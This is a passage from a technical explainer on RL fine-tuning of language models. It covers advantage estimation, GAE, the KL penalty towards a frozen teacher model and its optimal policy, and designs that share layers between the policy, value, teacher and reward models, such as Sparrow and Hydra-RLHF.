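The probabilities always add up to 1, so changing the parameters cannot change their sum. Schulman and colleagues prove a slightly more general result, in which the baseline may depend on anything that came before the token, but not on the token itself or on what follows. For example, a baseline equal to the reward that the response later earned would make every advantage zero.

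A baseline can remove much of the noise in policy-gradient updates. Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens with probability 0.5 each, and a reward model scores the first 11 and the second 10. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the first token's logit is 0.5 if the policy samples the first token and −0.5 if it samples the second. Without a baseline, the two possible updates are 5.5 and −5. Their average is 0.25, which correctly raises the first token's logit, but their standard deviation is 5.25. Reducing the standard error to the size of the average would take 441 samples.

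With a baseline of 10.5, the rewards become advantages of 0.5 and −0.5. Both possible updates are then 0.25, so a single sample gives the correct update whichever token it contains. In real training, some noise always remains because later tokens add randomness. The baseline also has to be reasonably close to the expected return. Here, a baseline of 21 would make the updates just as noisy as having no baseline.

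The expected return is a natural choice, and Schulman and colleagues state that using the exact advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance.

### Training on squared errors

The usual loss for a value head is the squared difference between its prediction and a target:

$$L(\phi)=\frac{1}{2}\left(V_\phi(s_t)-\hat G_t\right)^2.$$

The simplest target $\hat G_t$ is the return the response actually earned. With a binary reward, this is always 0 or 1 for a single response, but the prediction that minimises the average squared error is the mean return. If a prefix leads to success with probability $p$, a prediction $v$ has expected squared error $p(1-v)^2+(1-p)v^2$, which is smallest at $v=p$.

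The policy rarely produces the same long prefix twice, so the value head is almost never trained on several outcomes for one prefix. It has to average over prefixes with similar hidden states instead. How well this works has to be measured, and learned values are often systematically wrong.

Schulman and colleagues compute advantages before updating the value function on the current batch. If they first fitted the value function perfectly to the new outcomes, the advantages would be zero, and so would the policy gradient.

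### Temporal-difference errors

The value head makes a new prediction after every token, so training can also use the change from one prediction to the next. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

The temporal-difference error is the immediate reward plus the new value prediction, minus the old one. After the last token there is no future reward to predict, so the new value is zero and the error is the reward minus the old prediction.

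Take a response of four tokens with a final reward of 1, no other rewards and no discount. The value head predicts 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 before the four tokens. The TD errors are then:

- first token: 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1
- second token: 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3
- third token: 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5
- fourth token: 1 − 0.8 = 0.2

They add up to 0.5, the difference between the final reward and the first prediction. The value head has divided that difference among the four tokens. The second token lowered the chance of success and the third raised it by more, as might happen if the policy made a mistake and then corrected it.

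If the predictions are exact, each TD error equals the advantage of its token, because adding a token to a text is deterministic. Errors in the predictions lead to errors in the credit. For example, if the true value was 0.7 where the value head predicted 0.3, the second token should have had a TD error of 0.1. Its TD error of −0.3 would then penalize a token that had helped.

### Generalised advantage estimation

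An advantage estimate can rely less on the value head by waiting longer before it uses a prediction. For the second token, the estimate after one step is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. After two steps it is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and at the end of the response it is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues analysed and named, takes a weighted average of all these estimates. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets the weights, and the average simplifies to a sum of TD errors:

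$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\cdots.$$

Software computes the advantages backwards from the last token, using $\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\hat A_{t+1}$. At $\lambda=0.5$ in the example, the fourth token's advantage is 0.2. The third token's is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, the second's is −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0, and the first's is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

| Token | Value before it | Advantage, λ = 0 (TD error) | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
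|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Fourth | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The update for the second token differs across the three settings. At $\lambda=0$, training makes the token less probable, because the predicted chance of success fell as soon as the policy wrote it. At $\lambda=1$, training makes it more probable, because the response succeeded and the predicted chance beforehand was only 0.6. At $\lambda=0.5$, the immediate drop and the later recovery cancel out, so the token has no direct effect on the update.

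The update at $\lambda=1$ is correct on average, even if it reinforces a harmful second token in this example. If the predictions of 0.6 and 0.3 are exact, 30% of responses containing this token succeed, including the one in the example, and 70% fail. The token gets an advantage of 0.4 in each success and −0.6 in each failure, so its average advantage is −0.3, the same as the TD error.

With $\lambda=1$, the advantage is the return minus the value before the token. The prediction of 0.3 after the second token isn't used in that token's advantage, so an error in the prediction doesn't affect it. However, the advantage includes noise from everything the policy does later. With $\lambda=0$, that noise disappears, but any error in the predictions directly affects the update. Schulman and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between variance and bias. Unlike lowering $\lambda$, setting the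 discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 introduces bias even if the value head is perfect.

The choice of $\lambda$ also changes the value head's targets if developers define each target as the old prediction plus the estimated advantage. At $\lambda=1$, all four targets in the example are 1, the actual return. At $\lambda=0.5$, they are 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 1. Schulman and colleagues tried both kinds of target and noticed no difference in performance.

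The best $\lambda$ for the policy depends on the task. When Schulman and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk, values between 0.96 and 0.99 worked best. Relying on TD errors alone introduced too much bias. For teaching the robot to stand up, 0.96 and 1 worked about equally well. These experiments used small networks and rewards at every step, so they are only a rough guide to language models.

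Lambert gives $\lambda=0.95$ as a common default for language models. At that setting, a TD error 100 tokens later has a weight of only 0.6%, so in a long response the final reward reaches the early tokens almost entirely through the value head's predictions. *Start Classifying* found that $\lambda=1$ worked best for the policy in experiments that trained models on mathematics with a single reward at the end. This suggests that a low $\lambda$ helps only if the value head is accurate enough to assign credit well.

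### When the KL penalty counts as reward

In many PPO systems, the software subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token. The reward for token $t$ becomes

$$\tilde r_t=r_t-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

As Lambert notes, the value head then has to predict the return after these deductions. Its output is no longer a probability of success, even if the task reward is 0 or 1.

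Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-ratios for the four tokens in the example are 0.2, 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. The penalties are then 0.02, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.05, and they reduce the returns from 1 each to 0.80, 0.82, 0.92 and 0.95. Earlier tokens have lower returns because each return includes the token's own penalty and all later ones.

The effect can be large in long responses. If a response has 1,000 tokens, an average log-ratio of 0.05 and a $\beta$ of 0.01, the expected total penalty is 0.5. At the first token, a policy with a 60% chance of success then has a value of only 0.1, and on a problem it can never solve, the value is −0.5. Near the end of the response, the value is close to the probability of success because few penalties remain.

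A value head that left out the penalty would overestimate the return, mostly at the start of a response. At $\lambda=1$, this would only make it a worse baseline, but at lower settings it would also bias the advantages. Each token's advantage would still include its own penalty, but the value head would not lower that advantage when the token led to text with large penalties later. Some algorithms instead put the penalty in the loss as a separate term, so a value head only has to predict the task reward.

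Definitions of the advantage also differ in whether they include the current token's own penalty. PPO software deducts it before computing the TD error. Do and colleagues leave it out of the Q-value, and show that under the best policy $\pi^*$ for the penalised objective, the advantage defined in this way satisfies

$$A^*(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

The right-hand side is the penalty for choosing token $a$. PPO's convention subtracts this penalty, so every token has an advantage of zero at the optimum. The policy still gives some tokens a higher probability than the teacher does, but making them any more probable would add more penalty than reward.

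## The teacher head: a frozen model that restrains the policy

Without a teacher (a frozen copy of the starting model), the objective is just the expected reward. The policy that maximises it puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration, because the objective does not reward variety. Glaese and colleagues cite the same collapse as their reason for using a teacher with Sparrow.

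### The penalised objective

For a prompt $x$, training with a teacher maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad
\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the teacher, and the KL divergence is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. The coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted per nat. At $\beta=0.1$, a policy 3 nats from the teacher needs 0.3 more reward than the teacher to match it on the objective. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so a good $\beta$ for one reward model may be a poor one for another.

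Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so the log-ratio for a response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Averaging that sum over the policy's responses gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\bigr)\right].$$

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) uses this equality to treat a penalty on whole responses and a penalty on single tokens as the same thing, which is correct as long as there is no discount. The prefixes $s_t$ come from the policy's own responses, so a disagreement with the teacher at a prefix the policy never reaches adds nothing to the penalty.

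In the three-token example, let the starting probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 be the teacher's. Rewarding the second token changed the policy's probabilities to 0.362, 0.551 and 0.087. The divergence is

$$0.362\ln\frac{0.362}{0.665}+0.551\ln\frac{0.551}{0.245}+0.087\ln\frac{0.087}{0.090}\approx-0.220+0.447-0.003=0.224.$$

Single terms can be negative, but the total never is. A policy that moved this far at each of 500 tokens would be 112 nats from the teacher. Even at $\beta=0.01$, the penalty would be 1.12, more than the reward for a correct answer.

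### The direction of the divergence

Swapping the two distributions changes the divergence. In the example, the divergence from the teacher to the updated policy is 0.209 nats, close to the 0.224 nats in the other direction because the change is moderate. The two values differ much more when the change is larger. The table shows cases where the total probability of a response, or a group of responses, changes while everything else stays in proportion.

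| Change from teacher to policy | KL(policy ‖ teacher) | KL(teacher ‖ policy) |
|---|---|---|
| From one in a million to 50% | 6.2 | 0.69 |
| From 50% to one in a million | 0.69 | 6.2 |

The usual penalty is the reverse KL, shown in the middle column, which averages the log-ratio over text that the policy produces. If the policy gives a response half the time and the teacher gives it a probability of one in a million, its log-ratio is 13.1 and counts with weight 0.5. A response that the policy has stopped giving has almost no weight, however probable it is under the teacher. Dropping it adds to the penalty only because the probabilities of other responses have to rise to fill the gap. Dropping responses with a total teacher probability of $m$ adds a penalty of $-\ln(1-m)$, which is 0.69 nats for $m = 0.5$ and 2.30 nats for $m = 0.9$.

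The penalty thus discourages text the starting model would be unlikely to write, but does much less to preserve the range of what that model could write. Lambert, in *Regularization*, calls the reverse KL "mode seeking" and the opposite direction, the forward KL, "mode covering", where a mode is a separate cluster of likely responses. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, warn against applying this intuition to reinforcement learning, because it comes from fitting a simple distribution, such as a single bell curve, to a complicated one. A language model can represent many clusters at once, so how many it ends up with depends mainly on which policy maximises the objective.

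### The best policy under the penalty

That policy has a closed form. Multiply the teacher's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divide by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

To see why this is the best policy, solve the first equation for the reward, which gives $r=\beta\log Z+\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and substitute it into the objective. The teacher's probabilities cancel:

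$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum and $\beta\log Z$ is the highest score any policy can reach. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) proves the result this way. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls $\pi^*$ the "reward-tilted reference". Adding a constant to every reward leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged, because the constant cancels against $Z$. This is useful because reward models learn only the differences between rewards.

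For a single-token response, the formula is equivalent to adding $r/\beta$ to each of the teacher's scores before the softmax. Suppose the second token in the example earns a reward of 1, the others earn nothing, and $\beta$ is 1. The scores 2, 1 and 0 become 2, 2 and 0, and the optimal probabilities are 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. The objective is 0.351 for this optimal policy and 0.245 for the teacher. The updated policy from the example earns more reward than the optimal policy, 0.551, but after a penalty of 0.224 its objective is only 0.327. The next update should therefore lower the second token's probability, even though it is the only token with a reward.

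With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, only the teacher's success rate $p_0$ matters:

$$p^*=\frac{p_0\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_0\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p_0}.$$

For a problem that the teacher solves 10% of the time, the results are:

| β | Success rate of the best policy | Divergence from the teacher, in nats | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
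| 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.96 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 | 0.77 |

The divergence levels off at $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. This is the divergence of a policy that drops every wrong response and keeps the correct ones in the teacher's proportions. No further change would raise the reward.

Harder problems need a weaker penalty, meaning a smaller $\beta$. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability above the teacher's by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. If the teacher solves a problem once in a million attempts, the optimal policy then solves it only 2% of the time. Reaching a 50% success rate on that problem takes a $\beta$ of about 0.07, compared with about 0.46 for a problem the teacher solves 10% of the time. Using a single $\beta$ for a whole set of problems therefore restrains the policy most on the problems the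 teacher solves least often.

### How much variety the optimum keeps

GX-Chen and colleagues derive what the formula implies for any two responses:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

If both are correct and earn the same reward, the last term is zero. Suppose the teacher succeeds 10% of the time, using one method in 9% of its attempts and another in 1%. The best policy uses the two methods in the same nine-to-one ratio at every $\beta$, so weakening the penalty doesn't increase the rarer method's share of correct answers.

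If the rewards differ, a weak penalty magnifies the difference. At $\beta=0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 between two responses with equal probability under the teacher makes the better one $e^{100}$ (more than $10^{43}$) times more probable. In one of their simulations, one response had a reward of 0.75 and a teacher log-probability of −4.05, and another had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. They calculated from these values that the optimum would switch from the first to the second as $\beta$ fell below about 0.13. Trained policies switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

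*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues from the same closed form that the penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to every action that the teacher allows. The premise is correct, but a probability of $10^{-43}$ is effectively zero. The penalty prevents collapse in practice only when $\beta$ is large compared with the differences in reward.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy changes the reward and keeps the penalty. Among the responses above a quality threshold, they take the one with the highest teacher probability as a reference. Each response above the threshold then receives the reference's reward, plus $\beta$ times the reference's teacher log-probability minus its own. In the example with two methods and $\beta=0.5$, the rarer method would receive an extra $0.5\ln 9=1.10$, and the best policy would use both methods equally often.

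A forward KL penalty leads to a different optimum, which *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and GX-Chen and colleagues both derive. In the latter's notation it is

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the problem with a teacher success rate of 10%, this gives 0.59 at $\beta=0.5$ and 0.91 at $\beta=0.1$, compared with 0.45 and 0.9996 for the usual penalty. As $\beta$ falls, the probability of failure shrinks only in proportion to $\beta$ under the forward KL, but exponentially under the reverse KL. Equally good responses keep the teacher's proportions in both cases, so the forward KL does not help the rarer method either.

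This may explain why the reverse KL worked better than the forward KL in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The paper suggests that the forward KL kept the output more random than was useful. Keeping the teacher's range of responses is a drawback when most alternatives to a correct answer are wrong. The result comes from a single small model and might not carry over to open-ended writing.

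### The optimum as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result. The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form, with the teacher as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that Bayesian inference is the best way to understand training with a teacher. In the binary example, the prior odds of a correct response are 1 to 9. At $\beta=0.5$ the reward multiplies them by $e^2=7.39$, which gives odds of 0.82 to 1, or a probability of 45%.

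A network may not be able to represent the posterior exactly, so training moves it towards the closest policy it can represent. Since $J=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the divergence from the posterior, which statisticians call variational inference.

This reading separates training failures caused by a wrong target distribution, because the reward or $\beta$ is badly chosen, from those where the target is right but the trained policy approximates it poorly. It also suggests other ways to reach the same target. For example, to get a model that never swears, developers can define the target as the teacher's distribution with all responses containing swear words removed. They can then train a policy towards that target, or sample from the teacher and discard those responses.

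Korbak, Perez and Buckley go on to question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework at all. They argue that maximising reward without a divergence term makes the model degenerate, while some methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning work about as well as the standard approach. They conclude that the divergence accounts for the success. Their argument is fair as a description of the objective, but the Bayesian vocabulary can mislead, because developers set the strength of the "evidence" by choosing $\beta$ rather than deriving it from observations. Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that their view gives little guidance on such choices. They also credit the approach with preserving the diversity of the original model, but GX-Chen and colleagues show that at low $\beta$ the posterior itself may consist almost entirely of one response.

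### Soft values, where teacher and value head meet

The highest attainable objective, $\beta\log Z$, is the optimal value from the previous section. Researchers call it a soft value. For a prefix, it satisfies

$$V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta},\qquad
\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}.$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the soft value of the text after token $a$ is added, plus any task reward for that token. The second equation gives the best policy from the teacher's probabilities and the soft values, with no further search.

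Suppose the teacher is completing "27 × 43 = 35² − 8² =" with the probabilities given earlier. It writes "1225" next 20% of the time, and it finishes correctly 90% of the time after that token and 2.5% of the time after any other. With $\beta=0.5$, the soft value is 0.41 before the next token, 0.95 after "1225", and 0.07 after any other token. The best policy writes "1225" with probability $0.2\times e^{(0.955-0.412)/0.5}=0.59$. It finishes correctly 65% of the time, but its soft value is only 0.41 because it diverges from the teacher by 0.47 nats.

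Most systems use the teacher and the value head separately, one for the penalty and the other for the baseline. Brown and colleagues' KL-regularised Q-learning, or KLQ, combines them. Rearranging the second equation gives a Q-function made of the three heads' outputs:

$$Q_\theta(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+V_\theta(s).$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the teacher, so the logarithm is zero and every token has the same Q-value. KLQ trains this sum like an ordinary value head, using a squared error on targets that mix observed rewards with later predictions, as GAE does. The policy has no separate loss. If a token leads to a higher return than its Q-value, reducing the error raises both the value of the prefix and the probability of the token.

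Brown and colleagues compared KLQ with PPO on summarising Reddit posts and writing single replies in a dialogue, using a policy with 1 billion parameters. The two methods reached similar rewards at similar distances from the teacher. A language model acting as judge preferred KLQ's responses at every penalty strength they tried, but the comparison used only 32 prompts per task for each setting. Their theoretical result is more secure. It shows that KLQ's updates match those of a modified PPO that penalises divergence from both the teacher and the previous policy. A soft value function is therefore a workable alternative, but it has not yet shown a clear advantage in training.

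### The old policy and the entropy bonus

PPO already compares the policy's probabilities with those of the old policy, which generated the current batch. One variant replaces clipping with a KL penalty towards the old policy, which makes this comparison look even more like the one with the teacher. But the two comparisons have very different effects over a whole training run.

In the earlier problem with a 10% success rate and $\beta=0.5$, suppose that each round of training reaches its optimum exactly. With a fixed teacher, which limits how far the policy can move in total, the success rate rises to 45% and stays there. If each round instead penalises divergence from the policy at the end of the previous round, only the movement within each round is limited, and the success rate rises to 45%, then 86%, then 98%.

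*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that a reverse KL penalty towards the old policy subtracts $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}})$ from each advantage. This term is zero at the first update on every batch, because the two policies are then equal. The corresponding term for the teacher, however, is generally nonzero once the policy has moved, and it keeps pulling the policy towards the teacher for the rest of training.

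An entropy bonus rewards the policy for being random. Entropy is the average of $-\log\pi$, and a lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* relates it to the penalty:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi)+\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a).$$

The penalty thus contains an entropy bonus $H(\pi)$ and a reward for choosing tokens that the teacher considers likely. An entropy bonus alone is equivalent to a penalty towards a teacher that gives every token the same probability. In the three-token example, with a reward of 1 for the second token and $\beta=1$, it would give the tokens probabilities of 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212. The third token would rise from 9% to 21% without earning any reward, whereas the penalty towards the real teacher lowers it to 6%. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the same bonus would leave the rewarded token with a probability of about 0.005%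 and spread nearly all the rest over tokens that make no sense in context.

### Where the idea came from

Before large language models, researchers often pretrained a text generator on data and then trained it further on a reward, which could overwrite what it had learned. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) kept a fixed copy of the pretrained network and used its probabilities throughout training. They took the approach from KL-control, a branch of control theory in which an agent earns reward while staying close to a prior policy. Their networks generated melodies and molecules, tasks for which they could write down some rules but no complete measure of quality. Listeners rated the melodies more pleasant than those of the pretrained network, and more of the molecules were chemically valid.

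Jaques and colleagues also tried adding only the fixed copy's log-probability to the reward. Without the entropy term, the best policy always picks the same token in a given context, so they had to reintroduce randomness when generating. The full KL penalty includes the entropy term, which makes the optimal policy random.

DeepMind's *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) uses the word "teacher" for a model that speeds up early learning rather than one that restrains the policy. The teacher was an agent already trained on 30 tasks in three-dimensional game worlds, and a new, larger student learned the same tasks. The loss included the cross-entropy from teacher to student, computed in the situations that the student encountered. This term has the same gradient as the forward KL. The student reached the teacher's final score in about 1 billion frames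 of play instead of 10 billion, and eventually beat it by 43%. The weight on the teacher's term adapted during training and was almost zero after 2 billion frames, whereas the penalty in language-model training usually lasts for the whole run.

Language-model developers adopted the version from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Working at OpenAI with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, they subtracted $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the score of a learned reward model. They gave three reasons for this penalty: it encourages entropy, it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid, and it was part of the task. Raters judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or descriptive, so the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic.

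Two runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different distances from the teacher, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target distance and adjusted $\beta$ to reach it. If $D$ is the measured divergence and $D^*$ the target, the relative error is $e=D/D^*-1$. They limited $e$ to the range from −0.2 to 0.2 and then multiplied $\beta$ by $1+0.1e$.

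For descriptive text, the target was 6 nats. If the measured divergence is 9 nats, the relative error is 0.5, the limit reduces it to 0.2, and $\beta$ grows by 2%. At that rate, $\beta$ doubles in 35 adjustments. For cheerful text, the target was 10 nats over 24 tokens, or 0.42 per token, almost twice the shift in the three-token example.

They also checked how close training came to the theoretical optimum for an automatic reward, which they estimated by sampling many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After 2 million training samples, the amount used in their main experiments, PPO's reward was still clearly below the optimum at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. The closed form therefore describes the policy that training approaches, but a real policy may stop well short of it.

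The adaptive controller fell out of use. An ablation in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) shows one possible problem with it. Once the policy had moved far from the teacher, the penalty dominated the reward, which began to fall midway through training. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) instead compared different values of the coefficient. Human ratings were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. Lambert reports that developers who keep the penalty have since gone back to a small fixed $\beta$.

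## One network with several heads, or several networks

PPO with a learned reward usually keeps at least four models in memory: the policy, the value model, the teacher and the reward model. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) estimated that training all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model this way would take about 220 GB on each GPU, while their GPUs had 80 GB each. All four models are normally built from one pretrained network, so much of that memory holds duplicates, and developers can let the models share layers instead. If the shared layers are frozen, the only drawback is that training can no longer improve them. Sharing layers that are still being trained is riskier, because each output's loss changes the hidden states that the other outputs depend on.

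### Sparrow: five stacks on one trunk

DeepMind's Sparrow is the clearest example of combining policy, value and teacher in one network. Its base model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters in 80 layers. Training also required three reward models, one for rule violations and two for raters' preferences. All the models share the lower 64 layers, which stay frozen at their pretrained values, and each has its own top 16 layers. Glaese and colleagues called this design a "hydra".

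Each 16-layer head has about 14 billion parameters. The value function is instead a small network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units, which takes the final hidden state of the policy's stack as input. According to the appendix, policy and value share parameters, although the main text lists policy, value and teacher as separate models. There are therefore five stacks: one for the teacher, three for the reward models, and one for the policy, which reinforcement learning changes.

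Five complete copies of Chinchilla would have 400 layers. The hydra has 64 + 5 × 16 = 144 layers, which reduces the total parameter count from about 350 billion to 126 billion. Training also requires gradients for only 16 layers and the small value network. The saving in computation is less clear. The policy and teacher can use the same hidden states from the trunk, since both process the same text, but the rule reward model needs a separate pass because its input places the dialogue inside a question about whether Sparrow followed a particular rule.

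The hydra design works only if the lower 64 of the 80 layers are unchanged in every model. Glaese and colleagues froze those layers during supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training too.

Glaese and colleagues trained with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy gradient method with a value function as baseline and no clipping. They added the policy's KL divergence from the teacher to the loss, not the reward, with a weight of 0.2. This term replaced the usual entropy bonus.

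### The two systems Sparrow built on

Sparrow's training setup came from two earlier DeepMind projects, both based on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) trained a policy to write questions that provoke offensive replies from a chatbot. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) trained GopherCite, which answers questions and quotes a source for each answer. Both used the same small value network on top of the policy's layers.

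| | Perez and colleagues | GopherCite | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers frozen, of 80 | 64 | 48 | 64 |
| Layers trained | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Teacher-KL weight | 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4 tried | 0.1 chosen over 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Source of the reward | separate 1.4-billion-parameter classifier | separate 7-billion-parameter reward model | three 70-billion-parameter reward models |

The last row helps explain why Sparrow needed a hydra. In the earlier projects, the reward model was tiny compared with the policy, so keeping it separate took few extra computing resources. Sparrow's reward models were each as large as its policy.

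The KL weights in the table are not directly comparable, so a larger weight doesn't show that the KL penalty constrained the policy more. Perez and colleagues, and Menick and colleagues for GopherCite, multiplied the KL term by $\alpha$ and the A2C loss by $1-\alpha$, so the penalty's weight relative to the reward is $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. That ratio is 0.43 to 0.67 for Perez and colleagues' settings and 0.11 for GopherCite's. The rewards also had different scales. Perez and colleagues used the negative logarithm of the probability that a reply was inoffensive, while Glaese and colleagues normalised the scores of Sparrow's reward models before adding them.

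Within one project, though, small changes in the weight had large effects. At $\alpha=0.4$, 13.9% of Perez and colleagues' questions drew an offensive reply. At 0.3, 42.3% did, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible".

### Recovering the teacher by switching off an adapter

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets a policy share all its layers with the teacher and still change in every one of them. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

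$$W=W_0+BA.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 128, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 128 columns, $A$ has 128 rows and 4,096 columns, and together they contain 1.05 million numbers. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which make up the adapter. $B$ normally starts at zero, so the policy and the teacher are identical at first. The software can recover the teacher exactly at any later point by leaving out $BA$.

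Santacroce and colleagues call this technique dynamic LoRA and also apply it to the value and reward models. The value model starts as a copy of the reward model, so switching off the value model's adapter gives back the reward model. This reduces the four base networks to two, which saved about 20% of memory without hurting performance.

Compared with Sparrow's design, LoRA saves more memory but less computation. The adapters sit throughout the network, so the policy's hidden states differ from the teacher's from almost the first layer, and the teacher needs its own full forward pass. The base weights must also be those of the model from which reinforcement learning started. If developers merge the adapters into the base weights partway through training, they lose the original teacher unless they have another copy.

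### Hydra-RLHF

Hydra-RLHF, Santacroce and colleagues' full method, reduces the two remaining networks to one. Before reinforcement learning, they train a single model with two linear heads, one for the next token and one for the reward. The loss is the supervised loss on the preferred response plus 0.1 times the reward-modeling loss on the pair of responses. They then freeze this model and add one adapter for the policy and another for the value model.

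Each training step uses one network in three states. With the policy adapter on, the network generates a response. With the value adapter on, it predicts the returns. With both adapters off, it produces the teacher's probabilities and the reward in a single pass.

The model weights for Llama 7B took up 15.9 GB per GPU, compared with 53.2 GB for PPO with LoRA on separate networks. Santacroce and colleagues used the freed memory to raise the batch size per GPU from 1 to 4, so total memory stayed at about 70 GB, but the time per sample fell from 18.75 to 6.47 seconds.

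They also tested a version in which policy and value share one adapter. The table gives each method's average win rate against all the others, as judged by GPT-4. The Llama results cover four datasets, and those for OPT, a smaller model, cover two.

| Method | Base networks | Adapters | Llama 7B | OPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | – | 48.6 | 49.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with a reward head | – | – | 48.5 | 43.5 |
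| PPO with LoRA on separate networks | 4 | 2 | 50.7 | 56.6 |
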